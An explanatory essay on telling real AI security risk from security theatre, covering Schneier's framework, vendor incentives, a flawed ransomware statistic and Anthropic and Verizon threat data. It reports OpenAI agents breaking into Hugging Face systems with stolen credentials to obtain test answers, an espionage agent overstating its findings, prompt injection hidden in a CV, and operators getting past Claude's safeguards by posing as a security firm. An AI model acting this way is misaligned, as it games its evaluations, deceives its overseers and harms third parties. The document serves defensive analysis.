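# Telling real AI security risk from security theatre in companies

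## What is security theatre, and what counts as an AI security risk?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier introduced the term in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), and for years the stock examples came from airports. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, National Guard troops stood in US terminals with unloaded guns. Companies have since applied the term to their own defences, and lately to those they buy against threats from artificial intelligence (AI). A company's security leader, often called the chief information security officer (CISO), decides what to spend on security and so has to judge these purchases. The security leader chooses among controls, which are products, settings, rules or procedures meant to reduce a security risk.

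In the book passage that introduces the term, quoted by the etymologist Barry Popik in *Security Theater*, Schneier grants that a good control should make people feel secure as well as protect them. He objects to controls that provide only the feeling, which he calls "palliative at best". Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, says more bluntly that theatre makes people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example is the photo ID check in an office lobby. A uniformed guard looking at cards resembles security, but nobody has explained how it protects anyone to know that a visitor owns a card with a photo on it.

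Companies often perform security theatre for auditors. In TechRadar's *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, a compliance director at Vanta, which sells compliance software, applies the term to work that proves a control existed on a past date but doesn't show whether it works today. Common examples are engineers losing a week to collecting screenshots and an incident plan that nobody has tested.

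### Feeling, reality and five questions

"Security" can mean either a state of mind or how well protected someone is. *The Feeling and Reality of Security* (Schneier, 2008) points out that people can feel secure when they are not, and can be secure without feeling it. A company that trusts an untested AI filter is an example of the first. An example of the second is a company whose staff dread fake phone calls from the boss, even though the company never makes a payment on the basis of a phone call.

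Schneier thinks the feeling and the reality of security usually converge when people can see the results, which takes enough good and bad examples and not too much emotion. If a burglar alarm is useless, crime rates will show it fairly soon. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before it bought an antiterrorism system and has none after, nobody can tell whether the system worked. Many new AI controls are closer to the second case, so a company that has seen no attacks since installing one has learned very little about whether it works.

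So the judgement needs some other basis than a quiet year. Schneier's answer, in *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, the first chapter of *Beyond Fear*, is a set of five questions to put to any measure:

1. What assets are you trying to protect?
2. What are the risks to those assets?
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks?
4. What other risks does the measure cause?
5. What costs and trade-offs does it impose?

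The five questions lead to a sixth, which is whether the risk reduction in question three is worth the new risks in question four plus the costs in question five. Schneier admits that the questions look obvious. The third is the hard one because it requires knowing how the measure performs in real use against real attackers, and the maker's literature is no substitute for that.

### One banner, five answers

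In one of the simplest AI controls, a company uses a line of text above its staff chatbot's input box to tell employees not to paste in passwords, customer records or other secrets.

The assets are the secrets, and they differ in whether a company can undo a leak. It can change a leaked password within minutes but cannot take back a leaked customer list.

The risks depend on what happens to the text after somebody submits it. The chatbot's provider may store it, train future models on it, or let too many people see it. In a draft guide from August 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says organisations should review a tool's retention, training, access and confidentiality settings before they submit anything sensitive, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. If the company has a contract under which the provider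 deletes the text quickly and never trains on it, little risk remains for the banner to reduce. The larger risk is probably shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their company has not approved. Employees who use free personal accounts never see the banner.

The nearest evidence on how well this works comes from an experiment on a related problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday tasks with an AI agent, a system that produces text and also uses tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. The researchers had rigged each agent to mislead its user. Some participants got a single disclaimer at the start, some got a small reminder beside every answer, and some got an alert that stopped them until they responded. Only 24% noticed the disclaimer. Among people given only the disclaimer, 8.6% sensed that something was wrong,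 compared with 20% of those given the reminder and 25% of those given the alert.

These figures apply only loosely to a banner against pasting, because recognising a password as a secret is easier than spotting a hijacked agent. The experiment also had no group without a warning, so it can rank the warnings but cannot show whether the weakest is better than none. Still, the alert helped more when users could easily check the agent's work. With a cover letter, it raised the share who sensed trouble from 6.3% to 40%. On an email task, where checking took more effort, the share rose from 9.3% to 15%. A password is also easy to recognise once somebody looks, so an alert that appears when the text in the box resembles a password would probably work much better than a permanent line above it.

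The main new risk is misplaced confidence. Li and colleagues found that participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards if they had been shown reminders or alerts, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system. Managers can make the same mistake about the banner and cross data leaks off their list of open problems. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (2026), Brian Blakley, the CISO of Bellini Capital, warns against a related error. He argues that companies should never count accepting a risk as fixing it, since a signature documents a decision but does not reduce the exposure.

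The banner takes only an hour of someone's time, a line of screen, and a little of the attention staff have left for warnings, so it is worth having. It becomes theatre when the company treats it as the solution to leaks and skips the contract, approved tool or alert that would have reduced the risk more.

### When theatre might be justified

Schneier spent years attacking security theatre, then partly changed his mind. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) begins in a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm at the door. The United States had recorded about 233 infant abductions over the previous 22 years, with some four million births a year, so a baby's chance of being abducted was about 1 in 375,000, far lower than the infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. The bracelets therefore made little sense as protection. He concluded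 that their main purpose was to reassure mothers whose babies the doctors kept taking away for tests, and that they were a reasonable purchase at a low price.

The same argument applies to any fear that exceeds the risk. Tamper-resistant packaging for medicines came in after well-publicised poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner with a syringe can get past it, but it brought the public's fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. Schneier adds that a hospital without bracelets might lose a lawsuit in front of a jury however good its statistics were, so the bracelets protect the hospital from lawsuits even if they do little to stop kidnappers. Stevenson reports in *Schneier's Keynote At Linux.conf.au* that Schneier told a conference audience in January 2008 that he used to dismiss security theatre as dumb, but that it was not.

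The best objection came from an audience member at another of Schneier's talks that spring, who asked what happens when the threat gets worse. People still feel as safe as the theatre made them feel, so they underestimate a danger that has become real. Glaskowsky (2008) reports the question in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, which broadly welcomes the change of view but still calls theatre "a kind of fraud".

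This objection seems close to decisive for AI threats. The defence works only if somebody knows that the fear is exaggerated, and the hospital could judge that from 22 years of counted abductions. Few AI threats have a record like that, and the technology behind them changes within months, so a fear that was exaggerated in one budget year may be justified in the next. Schneier did not push the defence very far. In his 2009 essay he criticises theatre again, saying that it uses up money that could go to better things and that leaders who want people to feel secure should act secure around them.

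### Four kinds of AI security risk

Discussions of AI tend to go wrong on Schneier's second question, about the risks, because "AI security risk" covers at least four different things. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, guidance released in December 2025, has three areas: securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first and third correspond to kinds of risk, and two more kinds need adding.

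**Attackers use AI against the company.** For example, a fraudster clones the finance director's voice and phones a clerk to demand an urgent transfer. Because the AI belongs to the attacker, a company that uses no AI still faces this risk. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, highlights three forms from the NIST draft: deepfakes (convincing synthetic audio or video of real people) aimed at staff, fraud with AI-generated material, and AI agents that exploit software flaws on their own.

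**Attackers target the company's own AI systems.** For example, a job applicant might hide a note in a CV telling the company's screening assistant to rank the applicant first. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. The potential harm grows with what the system can do. A hijacked assistant that only summarises CVs can spoil a shortlist, while one with access to a mailbox can forward its contents to a stranger. In November, NIST (2026) opened for comment a draft catalogue of attacks and mitigations that concentrates on agents.

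**Staff leak data into AI tools.** The banner was meant to reduce this risk. For example, an engineer pastes unreleased source code into a free chatbot to find a bug. The engineer means well, and nobody has attacked anything at this point.

**AI agents do damage with no attacker involved.** For example, an agent told to tidy a database might delete live customer records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), distinguishes this kind of risk from the second. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and that compromise the limits the operator set. A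 footnote excludes prompt injection because a hijacked agent is still following instructions, but from the wrong person.

That footnote matters for buying decisions. Suppose an agent wipes a folder. A filter on incoming email might have helped if an instruction in an email made the agent do it, but not if the agent arrived at the idea by itself. Restricting what the agent can delete would have limited the harm in both cases.

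The last two kinds are hardly security at all under Schneier's strict definition, which limits security to protection against the intentional and unwarranted actions of others and calls protection against accidents safety. He considers the line somewhat arbitrary, though, and says safety is often more important because accidents are so much more common. His definition also doesn't require an attacker to be human or malicious; a tiger trying to get into a car counts. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) recounts how, in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials, to get the answers to the test. For OpenAI, this was an agent doing damage that nobody had ordered. For Hugging Face, it was a break-in, and the agents were attackers in Schneier's sense.

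### A matter of degree

Under the 2009 definition, security theatre does nothing for security. Almost no control would qualify, since even the banner must stop somebody now and then. Schneier's looser wording from 2007 is more practical. He describes theatre as "primarily" designed to produce a feeling, and medicine packaging as "largely" theatre. The degree depends on whom the control has to stop. The packaging hinders a shopper who opens a jar on impulse but does nothing about a poisoner with a syringe.

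Whether a control works depends on the attacker, so security people write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, by what route, and to get what. Without one, nobody can say whether the control works. A guardrail is a filter, usually itself an AI model, that tries to spot and block harmful inputs or outputs of an AI system. It might, for example, stop a bored customer who copies a known trick from a web forum nearly every time, but it might be mostly theatre against someone who keeps rewording the trick until it gets through. The second person is carrying out an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular defence it faces rather than taken from a fixed list.

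The usual test is red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would. The result is normally an attack success rate, which can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals that the attacker eventually reaches. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times gets through at least once about 87% of the time, yet a seller can truthfully report a 1% success rate.

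Software flaws are also counted in two ways. A CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability with its own number, and a known exploited vulnerability is one that attackers are confirmed to have used. A report that AI has found thousands of CVEs gives little information about how many are known to have been exploited.

Security leaders need a common unit to compare controls against different risks. The usual one is expected annual loss, which is the number of times a harmful event is expected per year multiplied by its cost each time. A fraud expected once every five years, at $500,000 a time, has an expected annual loss of $100,000. A control that halves the fraud's frequency is worth at most $50,000 a year against it, regardless of how much the control reassures the board.

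## Why are AI threats oversold and weak controls bought?

To answer Schneier's third question, a security leader has to know how well a control works, and often only the company selling it offers an answer. The economist George Akerlof modelled this kind of market in a 1970 paper on used cars. His model is known as the market for lemons because bad cars are called "lemons".

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and his co-author Tyler Moore applied the model to security, using an example that appears in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are lemons worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't. A buyer picking at random might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons stay on the market, the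 price falls to about $1,000, and buyers willing to pay $2,000 for a good car can't get one.

Anderson and Moore think the same thing happens with security products. If users can't tell a good antivirus program from a bad one, they have no reason to pay $20 instead of $10. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, adds that secure products take longer to design and test, and that good security usually means leaving features out, so less secure rivals are cheaper, reach the market sooner and have more features. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, more than a hundred firewalls (products that filter network traffic) competed for buyers. The few that won were easy to set up and didn't annoy people, but they weren't the most secure.

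Schneier was writing about Secustick, a USB stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net tested one and found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could bypass its password, and that its data was not encrypted. Schneier also had an encrypted stick from Kingston, a well-known maker, but even he could not tell whether it was better than Secustick, because the two companies made the same claims.

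Sellers of AI guardrails can easily end up in the same position. Suppose one seller spends a year running adaptive attacks against its own filter and fixing whatever gets through, while another tests its filter once against a public list of known attacks. Both can advertise that they block 99% of attacks, but only the first has to recover a year's wages through its price.

### Signals, and sellers who don't know either

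Good sellers can escape this problem if they can prove themselves. The security specialist Adam Shostack describes what economists call a signal, a message that is cheap for a good seller to send and expensive for a bad one. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay proposed that the maker of a secure USB stick could send such a signal by promising $10,000 to any owner whose data a thief extracted. That promise costs almost nothing if the encryption works, but it would have ruined the maker of Secustick.

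The comparison with used cars holds when customers can't tell that a security product doesn't work. If they found out, a software company that wants them to buy the next version would soon get a bad name for selling bad products. But a customer that nobody happens to attack will probably renew a filter that stops nothing.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, also disputes the lemons account. He agrees that buyers can't tell whether a security product works but thinks sellers can't either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it is awkward, he may not tell the truth, and the next burglar will look for the gaps he missed. Grigg quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford on the difficulty of showing that a box works if its light is supposed to go on whenever there is a unicorn in the room.

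Grigg also puts the problem as a formula. If an attack costs *C* on average and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A control that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* is worth *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). The control that halved the $100,000 fraud was worth $50,000 a year, and if it also recovered a fifth of the money each time, it would be worth $60,000. Grigg argues that nobody does this calculation, though any finance department could, because neither party knows *S* or *s*.

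The disagreement matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. If sellers know how good their products are, buyers should demand warranties and unpublished test results. If sellers don't know, they have nothing to disclose, and someone has to find out. Grigg says that his evidence is anecdotal and that he knows of no study testing either view. Both seem partly true of AI controls, because the maker of a guardrail knows what its internal tests found but not what attackers will try next.

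### Who gets blamed

A company may buy a product it cannot judge because the person making the decision has different interests from the company. Grigg quotes Anderson as saying that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate, or even defective, because the supplier is a big name and this lowers their chance of getting fired when things go wrong. Anderson adds that corporate lawyers praise this as "due diligence".

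The incentive to buy a weak control can be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million breach through its AI assistant, and a well-known filter costing $100,000 a year would cut that to 1.9%. The filter saves $5,000 a year on average, so it is a bad purchase for the company. Now suppose that after a breach the security leader has a 50% chance of losing the job without the filter and a 10% chance with it. Buying the filter cuts the leader's yearly risk of dismissal from 1% to about 0.2%. Almost all of that reduction comes from the assumed gap between 50% and 10%, but a smaller gap would still give the leader a reason to buy. Wasting the money carries much less personal risk, because the waste is hard to notice in a year without a breach.

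Boards, auditors, insurers and customers know even less about the product, so they ask for things they can see. An auditor can confirm in ten minutes that a filter exists and that somebody is responsible for it, but few auditors have the skills and time to find out whether it stops attacks. A customer's questionnaire may include a yes-or-no question about whether the supplier filters the inputs to its AI systems. By Shostack's definition a "yes" is a poor signal, because a supplier with a useless filter can give it as easily as one with a good filter. Schneier complained of the same habit in product reviews, which ranked firewalls by packets per second and intrusion detection systems by how many attack signatures they held.

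Insurers ought to do better because they pay for the losses. American insurers backed the founding of Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests mechanical and electrical products. Grigg doubts that this model would work for security, because attackers study a standard and work around it. He expects companies to adopt "best practices" instead, meaning whatever everyone else has bought, mainly to avoid the costs that others would impose on them if they did something different.

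Theatre can therefore be rational for the buyer. Imagine a small software firm whose largest prospect, a bank, won't sign a $400,000 contract unless the firm runs a guardrail. The guardrail costs $30,000 and, under the firm's own threat model, would stop almost no attackers. The firm should still buy it, for much the same reason that Schneier's hospital bought ankle bracelets that would look good in a lawsuit. But the bank now carries much of the risk, as do its customers, who never saw the questionnaire. The bank may also hand over more sensitive data because it got the answer it wanted. Anderson, again as quoted by Grigg, lists the desire "to dump risk" among the real motives behind the design of security systems.

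The firm can handle this honestly by treating the $30,000 as a cost of winning the contract and keeping the risk on its list of open problems. It should also tell the bank what the filter doesn't stop. It would be deceiving the bank if it said the data was safe while knowing otherwise.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

A weak control is easier to sell when the threat looks enormous, and most buyers can't count attacks any better than they can test products. For example, a bad statistic from 2025 spread widely. It was about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

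In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) reported that criminal groups using AI were behind 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven platform that quantifies cyber risk.

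The figure counts every attack by eight ransomware groups that the paper labels "AI-enabled", 2,272 attacks in all. LockBit, the largest group, accounts for 815 of them. The paper doesn't define what counts as using AI. Under this method, if one LockBit member had used a chatbot once to edit a ransom note, all 815 attacks would count as AI attacks.

The paper divides 2,272 by 2,811 "total recorded ransomware events". But 2,811 is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups listed in a later table, so the total leaves out every other ransomware group. The 2,272 "AI" attacks are what remains after removing Play's 340 and Medusa's 199. Yet the table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. Elsewhere, the paper gives "almost 80%" as the ten groups' share of all ransomware, which is a different quantity.

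The evidence for the labels is thin. For four of the eight groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta), the paper cites advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, notes that none of these advisories mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, and without them the share falls from 81% to 20%. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the source is a web page whose title warns that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is no evidence about 2024. Among the sources cited beside the eight names, only the one for FunkSec, which made 74 attacks, has a title calling the group AI-powered. The paper also gives a longer list of 29 threat groups, citing a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, but here too it doesn't describe what any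 of the eight had done with AI.

The paper had been out for six months when the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups himself, said they were not using AI. He also objected that the paper described Emotet, a malware operation that had been gone for years, as AI-driven, and that it credited the ransomware group REvil with using AI to set its ransom demands, which CISA had never said.

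Marcus Hutchins also criticised the paper. As far as he could tell, it counted a group as having "used AI" if the group was known to use it "for anything in any capacity", and it never explained how even that was known. He had tracked many of the named groups in his job and said they did not use AI. The paper also gives the WannaCry ransomware as an example of an AI-powered attack. Hutchins is best known for stopping WannaCry in 2017, according to Expel's *AI malware*.

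The 80.83% figure fails because of the labels and the total. The mistakes about Emotet, REvil and WannaCry hurt the paper's credibility but don't change the figure, because these are illustrations and not among the eight groups counted. Ordinary software can also do many of the things those passages present as AI abilities, such as encrypting valuable files first or launching at the weekend.

According to Techzine, Beaumont thought the paper looked more like marketing than science, and critics alleged a conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration. Gooding adds that companies pay to join the MIT programme, and that the paper urged readers to adopt AI for managing cyber risk while citing Safe Security's marketing material. The title page gives the Safe Security authors' employer, but the paper has no statement about funding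 or board seats. None of this proves that anyone deliberately distorted the numbers. People can make mistakes like these honestly, though they may check less carefully when the answer suits them.

By then the figure had spread widely. In May 2025 the MIT programme's co-director, Stuart Madnick, stated it as fact at a members' conference, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI and Cybersecurity*. Siegel then chaired a panel that included Vidit Baxi, the paper's co-author from Safe Security. MIT Sloan later published an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September the news site Dataconomy (2025) put the figure in a headline, and the security blogger Rosenquist (2025) took it as a sign that criminals were adopting AI faster than the industry had predicted.

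The claim also grew as people repeated it. Siegel and colleagues had only sorted the groups and attributed the attacks to those "utilizing AI". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the attacks themselves "were powered by artificial intelligence" and described the data as comprehensive. *The era of AI ransomware is bad news for everyone*, a page on a site about ransomware defence, said that researchers had found evidence of AI "inside these attacks".

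MIT Sloan took the paper down in autumn 2025 and replaced it with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent ...". Siegel told reporters that he and his co-authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but the paper had already claimed to measure AI use in ransomware, to two decimal places. MIT Sloan also retitled its article and cut the references to the paper. In May 2026, an editor's note on the edited article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still described the paper as "being updated". No revised version seems to have appeared.

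### Questions to ask of a threat statistic

A reader without any special knowledge of ransomware could have found most of these problems by asking five things:

1. **What counted as AI?** A gang that writes its emails with a chatbot is a different threat from software that runs an attack by itself.
2. **Out of how many cases, and which ones?** If there is a table, add it up.
3. **Who did the counting, and what did they look at?** Someone who has examined the victim's computers knows more than someone who has read about the attackers.
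4. **Who sells the remedy?** Look in the recommendations at the end as well as in the list of authors.
5. **Do independent data agree?** Ten articles that all go back to one paper are one source.

Surveys often fail on the third question. In October 2025, a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, found that 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Gooding notes that the survey offered no evidence of such attacks, and the threat analyst Harlan Carvey said that surveys like this measure what security leaders fear. That fear may come from earlier headlines, so a vendor that quotes the survey to security leaders is partly using their existing fears to sell to them.

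The fourth question is easy to take too far. Companies that suffer a break-in seldom publish what happened, but they usually call in a specialist firm, which sees the evidence. A security leader who ignored everyone with something to sell would therefore have very little data, and would also have missed the correction. Socket sells security products, and so does Expel, which employs Hutchins. Gooding's case against the 80% figure rests partly on data from Verizon, Mandiant and Sophos, all of which sell security services. Their findings are easier to believe because an AI scare would have been good for their business, yet they reported that attackers mostly got in by familiar means such as stolen passwords.

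Even a useful vendor report needs to be read critically. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of the attacks, compromised credentials for 23%, and software vulnerabilities for 18%. Sophos, which sells email protection, concluded that advanced email protection belongs near the top of the 2026 investment list. That may well be right, but it relies on what the victims believed had happened to them. The figures also don't show how much AI contributed, because a phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. For the same reason, Beaumont's point that incident responders keep seeing the same old entry methods doesn't rule out AI's involvement in those attacks.

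Siegel may also turn out to be right about the direction. Late in 2025 Beaumont wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. In July 2026 the security vendor Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack, which it called JADEPUFFER, carried out by an AI agent. According to SoftwareSeni, the agent failed at a login, worked out why, and had a working alternative running 31 seconds later, with no human help. Sysdig has products to sell too, but it described a particular attack and named the software flaw the agent used to get in, details that other researchers can check.

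## How much has AI changed the attacks companies face?

The JADEPUFFER case shows that an AI agent can carry out a ransomware attack, but we can't judge from one case how common such attacks are, and the withdrawn ransomware paper provides no usable figure. Better evidence would have to come from both breach investigators and AI companies. Investigators know how the attackers got in but can seldom tell whether they used a chatbot, while AI companies can see what criminals ask their models to do but rarely learn whether the attack worked.

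### How attackers got in during 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company published in May, draws on both. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which someone unauthorised got hold of data. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed cases, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. The incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, so they predate the AI models released in 2026.

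Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, which accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing stayed at 16%. Stolen credentials, previously the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon excludes breaches caused by staff mistakes or dishonest insiders from these shares.

Some of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. This year it added a category for pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, often by phone. Pretexting accounted for 6% of breaches, including some that Verizon would previously have counted under credentials. Without the new category, the credentials figure would have been 16% instead of 13%. These shares also count only the attacker's first step. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so the 13% figure is not a reason for companies to worry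 less about passwords.

The breach records in Verizon's 2026 report can't show whether AI caused the jump in vulnerability exploitation, because they don't identify which attackers had help from AI. Verizon also collected more cases in bulk this year from big public extortion and spying campaigns, which may have changed the mix of breaches. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, says AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", but in the note inside the report's cover, Verizon asks for "Refinement, not revolution".

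### What 793 malicious users wanted from Claude

To learn how attackers use AI, Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supplied data on 793 users it had caught using Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risk.

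Verizon then asked whether AI was helping these people do anything unusual. For each technique, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE already lists as using it, assuming that a technique with few known tools is rare in practice. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. The users were mostly asking Claude for things they could have found elsewhere with more effort. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect, but says this may be out of date by the time people read it.

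The evidence on phishing partly supports this view. Of the network break-in techniques these users sought help with, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% exploited vulnerabilities. But phishing's share of breaches has barely changed for years, and Verizon suspects that AI-written emails don't fool staff much more often than earlier phishing emails did. That is plausible, but phishing's share can stay flat while the number of phishing attacks rises, if attacks by other routes rise too.

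A bigger weakness of the rarity result is that ATT&CK lists only techniques people have already seen. Verizon's "rare" therefore means uncommon within the catalogue, and a new technique would have no entry. The catalogue also divides an attack into separate steps and has no entry for an AI agent that chains them together by itself, so it would not show whether one attacker could now hit many companies at once. The finding is good evidence about individual techniques but poor evidence about the speed, staffing and scale of attacks.

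### From 33% to 56%

In June, Anthropic published its own longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. This does not independently confirm Verizon's report, because the analysis uses the eleven months of data that Anthropic had given Verizon, plus one more month.

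The meaning of the rise depends on how the score is calculated. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic's score, which runs from 0 to 100, instead adds three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage resulted or could have. In an invented example, a user with obvious criminal intent gets 30 points for the first part, 30 for persuading Claude to produce working malware, and none for impact because there is no sign that anyone used it. That user scores 60, but would score zero if the parts were multiplied.

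Guru and colleagues want the score of 60 because their job is to spot that person before the malware is used. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a security leader can't use it as the frequency when calculating expected annual loss. A rise from 33% to 56% does not mean that attackers broke into, or tried to break into, 70% more companies.

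Most of the movement was from low to medium risk, and the underlying behaviour changed less than the headline figure would lead you to expect. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year. Use of Claude for account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a network) rose 8.9%, and use for automated data theft rose 6.2%. Help with building tools such as malware fell 12%, and help with phishing fell 8.6%. The score gives extra weight to work inside a victim's network, so if many accounts were just below the cut-off, a modest shift towards that work could have moved many of them above it.

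Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets the shift as attackers using AI more after they have broken in. Most were not yet doing this. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to write malware and only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a broad range of techniques, which used to suggest a well-funded, experienced group, is no longer strong evidence of one.

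The design leaves several things unknown:

- It covers one provider. A criminal who runs an open model on a private server never appears in it.
- It covers only people Anthropic caught, and among those only the ones who left enough detail to classify. Careful attackers are probably missing.
- It reports shares of banned accounts, so it gives no estimate of how many attacks took place.
- Detection changed during the year. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic says it expanded its detection after a spying campaign it discovered in September 2025, which is roughly when the second half of the study began.

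The direction of the trend is probably right, since other agencies later reported something similar, but companies should not report its size to their boards as "AI attacks up 70%".

### The spying campaign of September 2025

The spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the strongest evidence that AI has changed the kind of attack a company can face, as well as the pace. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

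People chose the targets, and the agent did most of the rest, from exploring the victims' systems and finding weaknesses to collecting passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. It asked its human operators for approval at important points, such as before breaking in or using the stolen passwords. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours getting into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and says in its shorter announcement that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

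The group mostly used ordinary, freely available security software. Anthropic gave it the maximum score of 100, even though its 30 ATT&CK techniques were no more than some accounts rated low risk had used. The new part was how little human labour the attack needed. A state hacking team has a limited number of skilled people, and each can normally work on only a few victims at a time. An agent that needs ten minutes of supervision for several hours of work greatly loosens that limit. This matters more than any new technique for companies that used to be safe because they weren't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time.

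The agent claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

### Reasons to doubt it

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects their complaints, most of which concern missing detail. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other companies can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. An offensive security specialist known as djnn pointed out that little in the report could be verified and that it didn't even name the tools. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders therefore couldn't find out whether they had been victims too.

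This criticism is fair, because the 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the number and speed of requests, and outsiders can't check it. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports similar doubts about how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the day after publishing it, changing its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

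Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in appearing to make powerful models, and it sells the kind of AI that it advised security teams to try using for defence. Meta had an interest too, since it had released open models. But the report is rather embarrassing for Anthropic, because its own product did the spying after the operators got past its safeguards by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm.

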